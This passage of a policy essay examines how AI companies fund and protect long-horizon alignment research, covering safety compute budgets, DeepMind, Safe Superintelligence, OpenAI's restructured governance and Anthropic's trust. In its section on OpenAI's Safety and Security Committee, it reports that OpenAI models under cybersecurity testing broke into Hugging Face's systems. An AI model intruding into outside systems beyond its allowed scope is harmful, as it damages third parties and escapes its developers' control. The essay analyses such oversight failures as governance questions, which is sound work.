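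Auditors might be able to avoid some of these judgements by enforcing publication instead of deciding whether each project is really about safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a minimum compute allocation for safety, with all code and outputs produced with it published, subject to limited exceptions. A company would hesitate to use this compute for capability research, since its rivals would get the results. But publishing routine release tests would give rivals little, so the rule would do much less to stop a company from running those tests in place of long-horizon work. The exceptions would also need checking, because some safety findings are dangerous to publish and a company might falsely claim that others are.

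### Measuring results instead

Judging safety work by its results could in principle make the labels less important. Researchers compare models on properties such as truthfulness using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But an improvement in safety scores may not be due to the safety budget.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. It combined models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single "capabilities score", then checked how closely their safety results tracked that score and the amount of compute used in training. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with both.

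Scores on benchmarks for alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness and static adversarial robustness (resistance to a fixed set of deceptive inputs) rose strongly with general capability. The link was relatively weak for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attackers who adapt their methods. More capable models tended to do worse on measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of the risk that a model could help make weapons.

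A company could therefore train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise and announce progress on safety that would have happened without a safety team. The improvement would still be good for users, but it wouldn't be evidence that the safety budget had achieved anything. A better test would compare models of similar general ability, one trained with a new safety method and one without it.

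The paper also concludes, more contentiously, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research and that empirical measurement should replace it. This doesn't follow from the correlations alone. They show that many existing benchmarks are poor evidence of safety progress, but theorists could reply that nobody can yet write a good benchmark for a system that doesn't exist. A company that funded only safety research with measurable gains would probably cut theoretical work first, even though that is the work product teams have the least reason to fund.

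### Emergency transfers and standing budgets

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is six times the roughly 25 people left on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company disbanded it. The transfer shows that a company can put product work aside quickly when its leaders think something else is more urgent.

However, it did little for long-horizon alignment research. Security, reliability and privacy matter to customers now, and product engineers can be useful in all three within weeks, but few could take over an interpretability experiment. If Anthropic counted all 150 as safety staff, its safety headcount would jump even though it had added no alignment researchers. Its share of compute going to safety might barely change, because fixing a security flaw uses far fewer chips than training a model.

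A standing budget pays for posts that continue after an emergency ends, so a researcher can begin a three-year project with some hope of finishing it. Managers who can transfer 150 people in a month can usually send them back just as fast. Alignment researchers would also be the obvious people to borrow during a crisis involving a misbehaving model, and their own projects would stop. To protect those projects, a company could let managers borrow researchers for a fixed period and require them to pay for replacements if the loan ran over.

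### Would a published share change behaviour?

OpenAI published a target for safety compute in 2023 but never reported how much it had used. Accounts of the Superalignment team suggest that the target alone had little effect on how managers assigned chips. Anthropic has published a measurement but no target. It plans to publish its measures regularly and has suggested that other companies report comparable ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The estimate covers one week, so it can't show whether publication influences later decisions.

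Dean and Larsen propose a more demanding scheme, in which a company would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, selected at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen expect this to prompt much internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't publishing falsehoods. They give no evidence for this, but it is plausible where a false statement brings legal liability. They therefore want the figures to move into financial disclosures or a legally required report as soon as possible, whereas Anthropic gave its 6 percent estimate in a blog post.

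The effect on rivals is more speculative. Larsen and Dean argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026, AI Futures Project blog version) that verified figures would let competitors and the public trust a company that claims to be slowing down, and that this could start a "race to the top" as evidence of danger grew. But competition over a published number gives every company a reason to define safety broadly, and Larsen and Dean list misclassifying capability work as safety work among the attacks that worry them most.

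Auditing may also be too imprecise to check safety budgets. Dean and Larsen believe that, with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example disclosure, research without significant capability effects takes only 4 percent of compute. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, it exceeds the entire share that a safety budget would protect. Their scheme is better suited to checking whether capability research has fallen from 64 percent to 20 percent.

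Even an accurate share can mislead, because it also depends on how much compute goes to other work. Suppose a company uses 6 units of research compute for safety and 94 for capabilities. If it halves capability research to 47 units, safety's share rises to about 11 percent, although safety research still gets 6 units. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the industry agrees to slow down. A company could also double its safety compute while quadrupling the total, and safety's share would halve. If companies published the amounts as well as the shares, readers could see what had changed in each case.

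The most serious objection is that spending and headcount are poor measures of research quality. Anthropic partly accepts this. It calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise. Twenty people with a good idea may achieve more than two hundred who repeat familiar tests. A report on spending could still reveal the kind of shortage that reportedly held back OpenAI's Superalignment team. To judge the quality of the research, outside specialists would have to read about the projects, and they could start with Dean and Larsen's random sample of descriptions.

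## Separate research organisations: DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI could close its Superalignment team because the team was part of the company. In principle, a separate organisation avoids this by giving the research its own charter, board or funders. It also has its own staff and chips, which a product manager at another company cannot claim when they need more capacity before a launch.

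A separate organisation can also sign a contract for chips and enforce it, which a team inside a company cannot do. If OpenAI had made its 2023 pledge of computing power in a contract with an independent institute, the institute's lawyers would probably have asked what "20 percent" meant before anyone signed.

How well a separate organisation protects research from product pressure depends on who owns it and who chooses its directors. A parent company that owns all the shares can usually replace the board and rewrite the charter, so a subsidiary with its own name and offices may be hardly better protected than a department. A start-up has no parent company, but it needs investors, who may want a product.

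### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and sold it to Google in January 2014. As a condition of the sale, Google agreed to create an ethics board. Hassabis later said it had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. These terms limited what Google could do with the research, but they gave the researchers no claim on Google's money or computers. Outsiders couldn't judge the board's independence, because DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on it.

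DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more autonomy from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among the options they proposed. A partial spin-out would presumably have left Google with a stake but not full control. The nonprofit structure could have gone further, since nonprofits usually have no shareholders who can sell them or take their profits.

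The founders believed that no single corporate entity should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to people familiar with the plans who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). This reported motive was broader than protecting a research budget. Long-horizon research would have benefited mainly as a side effect, because a board outside Google's control could have refused to move researchers to product work.

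In April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that talks on a more autonomous structure had ended, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the unit's research and its applications. Such a board could still catch mistakes, but most of its members worked for the company whose decisions it might need to oppose.

Google's motives are hard to document, but they are easier to guess. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, and under the nonprofit proposal it might have kept paying while someone else decided what to do with the technology. Few companies would accept that without a strong reason, and DeepMind had little to bargain with after selling itself.

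In April 2023, Google removed most of DeepMind's remaining separation from the company by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier. Hassabis ran the combined unit, so he gained influence over Google's most important models, but DeepMind was no longer separate from them.

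Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but said his main focus was a clear path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that the change followed a wave of employee complaints and several prominent departures. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, and some company sources partly blamed low morale.

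DeepMind therefore keeps its name and a founder as chairman, but it has no separate structure that would let it resist a decision by Pichai. Still, its record suggests that a patient owner can support long-term research without giving up control. For nine years before the merger, Google paid for research that often had no obvious product, and DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel prize for that work in 2024.

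AlphaFold was a scientific success rather than an alignment result, though, and Google could stop being patient at any time. An independent DeepMind would also have had to buy or negotiate for Google's chips just as demand for them took off, and its alignment researchers might have lost access to the models that Google Brain was building. Because the bid for independence failed, these researchers remained exposed to product pressure but kept access to the systems they needed to study.

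### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever tried to avoid having a parent company by founding Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. In its founding statement, SSI gave itself "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe system more capable than people. The founders promised to avoid the distraction of product cycles and said their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

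GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence* quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg that SSI would "not do anything else" until it had built safe superintelligence. He also said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. SSI's purpose is therefore well outside the safety work that is tied to product releases.

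But SSI also works on capabilities, which its founders planned to advance "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They didn't explain how they would measure whether it was ahead, and the statement reserves no share of staff or compute for alignment. Alignment researchers at SSI don't have to compete with customers for chips, but they may still have to compete with colleagues working on capabilities.

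The statement also left out how SSI would cover its expenses without a product to sell. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in Fortune that the founders had not explained how investors would earn a return or whether SSI would cap their profits.

SSI still raised $1 billion within four months, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In July 2026, Nvidia made what it called a "substantial investment". It did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, as did *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026), which cited one source. The three amounts add up to $8 billion, the same total The Economist gives.

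Despite this funding, SSI had published no research results by late August 2026, and for most of its existence its website had offered little beyond a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, 机器之心 reported. The secrecy is deliberate. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how training would have to change for models to learn as efficiently as people, he replied that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". SSI's researchers may be free to choose their questions, but competition still seems to limit what they can publish.

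### From no product to a first model

In the same interview, Sutskever softened the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He told Patel that SSI might change course if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. He also described a system that would leave the laboratory as a gifted but ignorant student and become competent through trial and error in real use, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*. On this view, release is part of the research. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping alignment work close to its products, although Sutskever founded SSI to get away from product cycles.

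In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, then said he had access to a new model and predicted it would be the year's most important release. He did not name its maker, but his firm has also invested in SSI. Both men would gain from public excitement about the company, and Sutskever confirmed neither claim. In October, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence* (Singh, 2026), an article on research-first start-ups, still described SSI by its single goal and mentioned no release.

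If SSI released a first model, investor pressure might not be the reason, since Sutskever had already given scientific reasons for an earlier release. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* cites an estimate that several of SSI's backers were pressing him to show progress towards a product. The newspaper doesn't identify who made the estimate, so it is weak evidence, but investors do have a financial incentive to press for one. An investor who bought in at a $32 billion valuation and wants a return of 10 percent a year needs the company to be worth about $52 billion after five years. Venture capitalists usually hope for much more than that, and SSI has no revenue to show them in the meantime.

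### Who pays for the computers

SSI would need chips even with patient shareholders. Before the Nvidia deal, it relied mainly on processors designed by Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects Nvidia's money and next-generation hardware to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said when the companies announced the deal.

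Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing its "closely guarded" research, and the two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Some of SSI's researchers may therefore spend time helping Nvidia improve its products, though this is a much lighter burden than running a chatbot for millions of users. Still, because Nvidia supplies both capital and machines, it would have a lot of influence over SSI if it became impatient.

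SSI needs such a backer because it decided to build its own frontier system. The $8 billion it has reportedly raised since its founding would last about eight months at the rate Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. It would cover the rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for more than eleven years. Anthropic's spending is rising quickly, but the comparison still suggests that a separate organisation could afford a large alignment programme for a long time if it did not also have to train frontier models.

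Such an organisation would have to study other companies' models. It could buy access to Claude or ChatGPT, but interpretability researchers need to see a model's internal computations, which companies don't offer to ordinary customers. It would therefore need an agreement with a developer, and the developer could offer only last year's model or decline to renew the agreement. SSI avoids this problem because it has its own system, and no other company can cut off its researchers' access. If Sutskever is right that progress requires a new way of learning, SSI may be studying the most relevant system, but its alignment methods may not transfer if superintelligence comes from larger versions of today's language models.

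### The research-first start-ups

SSI is one of a group of young companies, which some journalists call neolabs, that put research ahead of immediate sales. The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, with combined funding of $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had a commercial offering, and slightly more than half had published code.

Investors will evidently pay for research without immediate sales, at least for a while. The count is less informative about alignment, because the companies have different aims and some mainly want to make AI more capable. The money is also concentrated, with SSI accounting for about a third of the total if that total includes its $8 billion. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $2 billion and has already launched Tinker, a tool for customising AI models. All 29 companies are too young to show how long investors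 will wait.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dean told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop will have the separate legal form that Google refused DeepMind, but it will still depend on Google for cloud computing, and Google will also be an investor.

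### Has Safe Superintelligence worked?

The best argument for calling SSI a success is that it has done what its founders said it would. For more than two years it has paid over 50 people to work on one problem, and there is no sign that it has diverted their chips to handle a launch or an outage. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. SSI has also increased its resources without first building a product or a business, which many people would have thought impossible.

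However, Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, as the Hebrew edition of Globes reported in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. Other companies can still make better offers to a separate organisation's staff, even though they can't reassign them.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside SSI and its investors can tell what its researchers have produced with their protected time. Nvidia saw enough to invest, but a chipmaker can decide that research deserves more compute without considering whether it makes AI safer. SSI may have made important progress on alignment, or it may have spent most of its effort on a more efficient way for models to learn. Until it publishes work that other researchers can test, its record is evidence that investors will fund a laboratory without products, but it provides very little evidence that such a laboratory does better alignment research.

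## Nonprofit control: OpenAI

Safe Superintelligence needs investors who will wait for a product. OpenAI's founders instead put a nonprofit in charge, and its directors can in principle fund research that earns nothing or refuse a launch that would earn billions. This arrangement has had two versions, one before October 2025 and one since.

### The original chain of authority

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it expand, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit's board fully controlled how the subsidiary was run. Investors had no vote on who joined the board, and their profits were capped, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which it had obtained as an investor, did not cover AGI.

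The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) discusses this alongside similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's promise had more legal force than most because state attorneys general supervise charities and could act if the directors neglected the nonprofit's purpose.

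The nonprofit's control did not protect the Superalignment team. The directors may not have known that managers were reportedly refusing the team's requests for chips, since boards rarely see such decisions. They could have asked, but nobody has reported that they did.

### November 2023

The board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members made the decision without Altman and Brockman: Sutskever, the entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

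The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but its opponents could take the company's staff elsewhere, so they never needed to challenge the decision in court. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed their letter. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and in which they had expected to sell shares.

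Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair.

It is less clear whether this was a dispute about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and Taylor responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion. If Toner is right, the breakdown in trust was hard to separate from safety, because part-time directors can oversee safety only if executives tell them the truth.

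Either way, the nonprofit's legal power proved weak when staff and investors united against the board. A board that held back a profitable product to give researchers more time could face the same threat. It might be in a stronger position if some of the staff agreed with it and if it explained its reasons well, which the 2023 board did not do.

### From the first proposal to the agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and support charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October after news of the plan emerged. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*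 (2025) notes that, for OpenAI, this means all of humanity.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The company completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original proposal.

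| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's authority over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| When the mission conflicts with profit | The mission comes first | Directors may balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors may balance the two elsewhere |
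| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of shares, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of shares, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but "a significant downgrade" from the original structure. The biggest loss for long-horizon research is probably management control. The old board could have ordered the company to give an alignment team a tenth of its chips. The Foundation can now give that order directly only if it counts as a safety and security decision. Otherwise, it has to rely on the directors it appoints.

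### What the agreements require

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions for letting OpenAI's restructuring proceed. The fullest statement of these conditions is a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to on 27 October 2025. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

The Foundation controls the operating company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third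 of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements.

The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, though no outsider can take them away. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its rights. This would allow the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement gives the state no right to refuse consent.

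The directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide for themselves how to weigh its purpose against profit, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes. But on "safety and security issues", the agreement requires OpenAI's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This rule would do much to protect alignment research if it covered research budgets, but the agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues".

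The rule also applies only to directors. It doesn't cover an executive's decision to delay an alignment experiment to serve more customers, unless that decision reaches the board or one of its committees.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, and its authority covers the whole enterprise. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

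The term on staff and resources has attracted less attention but could matter more for research. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, models and access to advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. On a generous reading, this contract would let the Foundation set up its own small alignment group and demand that the company support it.

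The Foundation has shown no interest in doing so. In May 2026 a court heard OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's case against Altman and the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the operating company "does AI research and ensures safety".

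Not For Private Gain reported his testimony and objected that it left out the oversight role the Foundation had accepted seven months earlier. The trial did not undo the restructuring, and the Foundation still held its Class N shares in September 2026.

California can take a dispute over its agreement with the nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. An alignment researcher who believed that OpenAI had broken the terms could complain to the attorney general, but probably couldn't sue to enforce the agreement because the researcher isn't a party to it.

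### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also joined the operating company's board. These directors appoint themselves to run the company and oversee their own work. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement to avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together.

This argument has some merit. Separate directors would depend on executives for information, which Toner said could not be trusted in 2023. Directors who sit on both boards at least see the company's plans. But they also spend much of their time on revenue, fundraising and competition, and have to set all of that aside when a safety question comes up. The agreements require annual training to help them do this, given by outside lawyers and the operating company's own compliance chief.

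OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026. Both run companies that are large enough customers to be featured on OpenAI's website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is a business partner of OpenAI.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. None of this proves that a director put private interests first. But the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and Not For Private Gain found no public explanation of the standard it uses.

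The agreements also required a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and gave OpenAI a year to find one. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He can attend the operating company's board meetings but cannot vote.

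Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

*OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggested it might be a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Both criticisms may be fair, but they give OpenAI too little credit for whom it chose. It picked someone who has run a long-horizon alignment programme inside the company and would notice if a budget or staffing plan made such work impossible, when it could have met the requirement with another banker. When he joined, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem".

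The two states worded this requirement differently. Delaware asked for at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair. If "current" refers to the people on the board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify. OpenAI's description of a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone fits that reading. But California has little reason to insist on it, since an experienced outsider arguably serves the purpose better than an existing director who gives up one of two seats.

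After these changes, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Kolter and Christiano can ask questions and use the SSC's powers, but the other nine can outvote them on whom to appoint to the company's board and whether to keep the Class N shares.

### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in was the first serious test of the new structure. OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". SecurityBrief US reported that the company also briefed the committee regularly on tighter controls and their effects, and accepted that those controls would slow research. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

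Much less is known about the committee's role in the weeks before the attack. Not For Private Gain's reconstruction lists several decisions that seem to fall within the committee's remit. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs in May but did not understand them. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after a server crashed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about these events or asked it to approve resuming the tests.

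If nobody told the committee, its approval right has little value for decisions that engineers make in a few days. If it knew and agreed, its members misjudged the danger despite having the right information. The review could not determine impartially which happened, because the committee that oversaw it had been responsible for overseeing the same practices before the attack.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the incident. That rating goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. The attack shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but a company can run careless tests without any director weighing profit against safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth" and sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,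 alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

In October OpenAI had another dispute over safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company had dismissed people involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three of them published a letter answering allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The California agreement does not expressly give the SSC a say in who works on safety, so the committee relies for its information on employees whom management can dismiss.

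### The first year's assessments

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in its September 2026 report. It confirmed full compliance with five and "presumed" compliance with eight more for lack of evidence to the contrary. It rated OpenAI partially compliant with one and potentially noncompliant with three, called one uncertain, and left two open because their deadlines had not passed. It identified no definite breach. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority are both private.

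Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested two model delays. However, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and its known hires work on grants and general operations.

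*OpenAI Report Card* treats proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement of the agreement. The agreement is less specific, requiring the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and outsiders don't know what the Foundation has requested. If it has requested nothing, the failure may lie more with its directors than with the company's executives. Nine of those directors also sit on the board of the company they would be asking for resources.

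The two groups of critics disagree about whether the mission has changed. Not For Private Gain found it unchanged since the restructuring, while *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from the mission statement in the nonprofit's public filings, whose wording changed over the years. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that without an explicit reference to safety, it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. But Delaware's account of the mission includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so a court might still find that safety is part of the mission.

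OpenAI describes its structure much more favourably, and called it the industry's strongest form of "mission-focused governance" when the restructuring closed. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

The operating company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due in late October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September. OpenAI decides almost all of the report's contents, so it could comply without giving any figures for alignment research.

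Not For Private Gain asked for a report on eight topics, including how the SSC had used its authority and what resources it received. It did not ask how much compute or money OpenAI devotes to alignment, so even a report that covered all eight topics would not show outsiders whether long-horizon research had grown or shrunk.

### What a share sale would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public share sale (AP, 2026), which it aims to complete in 2027. It needs the money because it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The Foundation cannot cover losses of that size for long, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

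The sale would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares keep their powers whoever owns the rest. But it would slightly weaken the Foundation's defence against a shareholder vote to remove directors. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation still held its October 2025 stake of 26 percent, other shareholders would need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach the required two-thirds. If OpenAI then increased its share count by a tenth and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall below 24 percent and the others would need about 87 percent. Even a successful vote could remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would appoint their successors.

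A public share price could do more to change how directors behave. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion in September 2026. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times what OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest in its charitable programmes over a year. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this may reward speed.

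Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore losses to shareholders when they decide on safety. The rule gives less protection to a long research programme that the board treats as an ordinary budget item, because directors may then weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. Employees with shares they could sell at any time would also see each day how much the board's caution was costing them.

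A sale could, however, make the structure easier to inspect. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus, as Anthropic did, and describe to investors any arrangement that could stop it from releasing a product, probably including the terms of the SSC's approval right. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm before the sale that this right will survive it.

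## Trust control: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation can lose money when the company it oversees delays a release. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict with its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. In 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it also gave its co-founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

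### The original design

In 2023 Anthropic explained that directors of ordinary companies have strong reasons to put shareholders' finances first, because shareholders elect them and can remove or sue them, and because companies often pay them partly in shares. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could also weigh the public's interests, but the public could not vote out a director who ignored those interests. Anthropic wanted the trust to supply that missing accountability.

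The trust has five seats, for people who know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Legally, it is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who misuses its property, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, so its terms have to name someone who can enforce them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public or for Anthropic's researchers.

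Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors, though they must first consult the directors and the chief executive. Each term lasts one year, which makes it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the work. But a trustee who wants to sustain a long dispute with the company also needs the other trustees' support every year.

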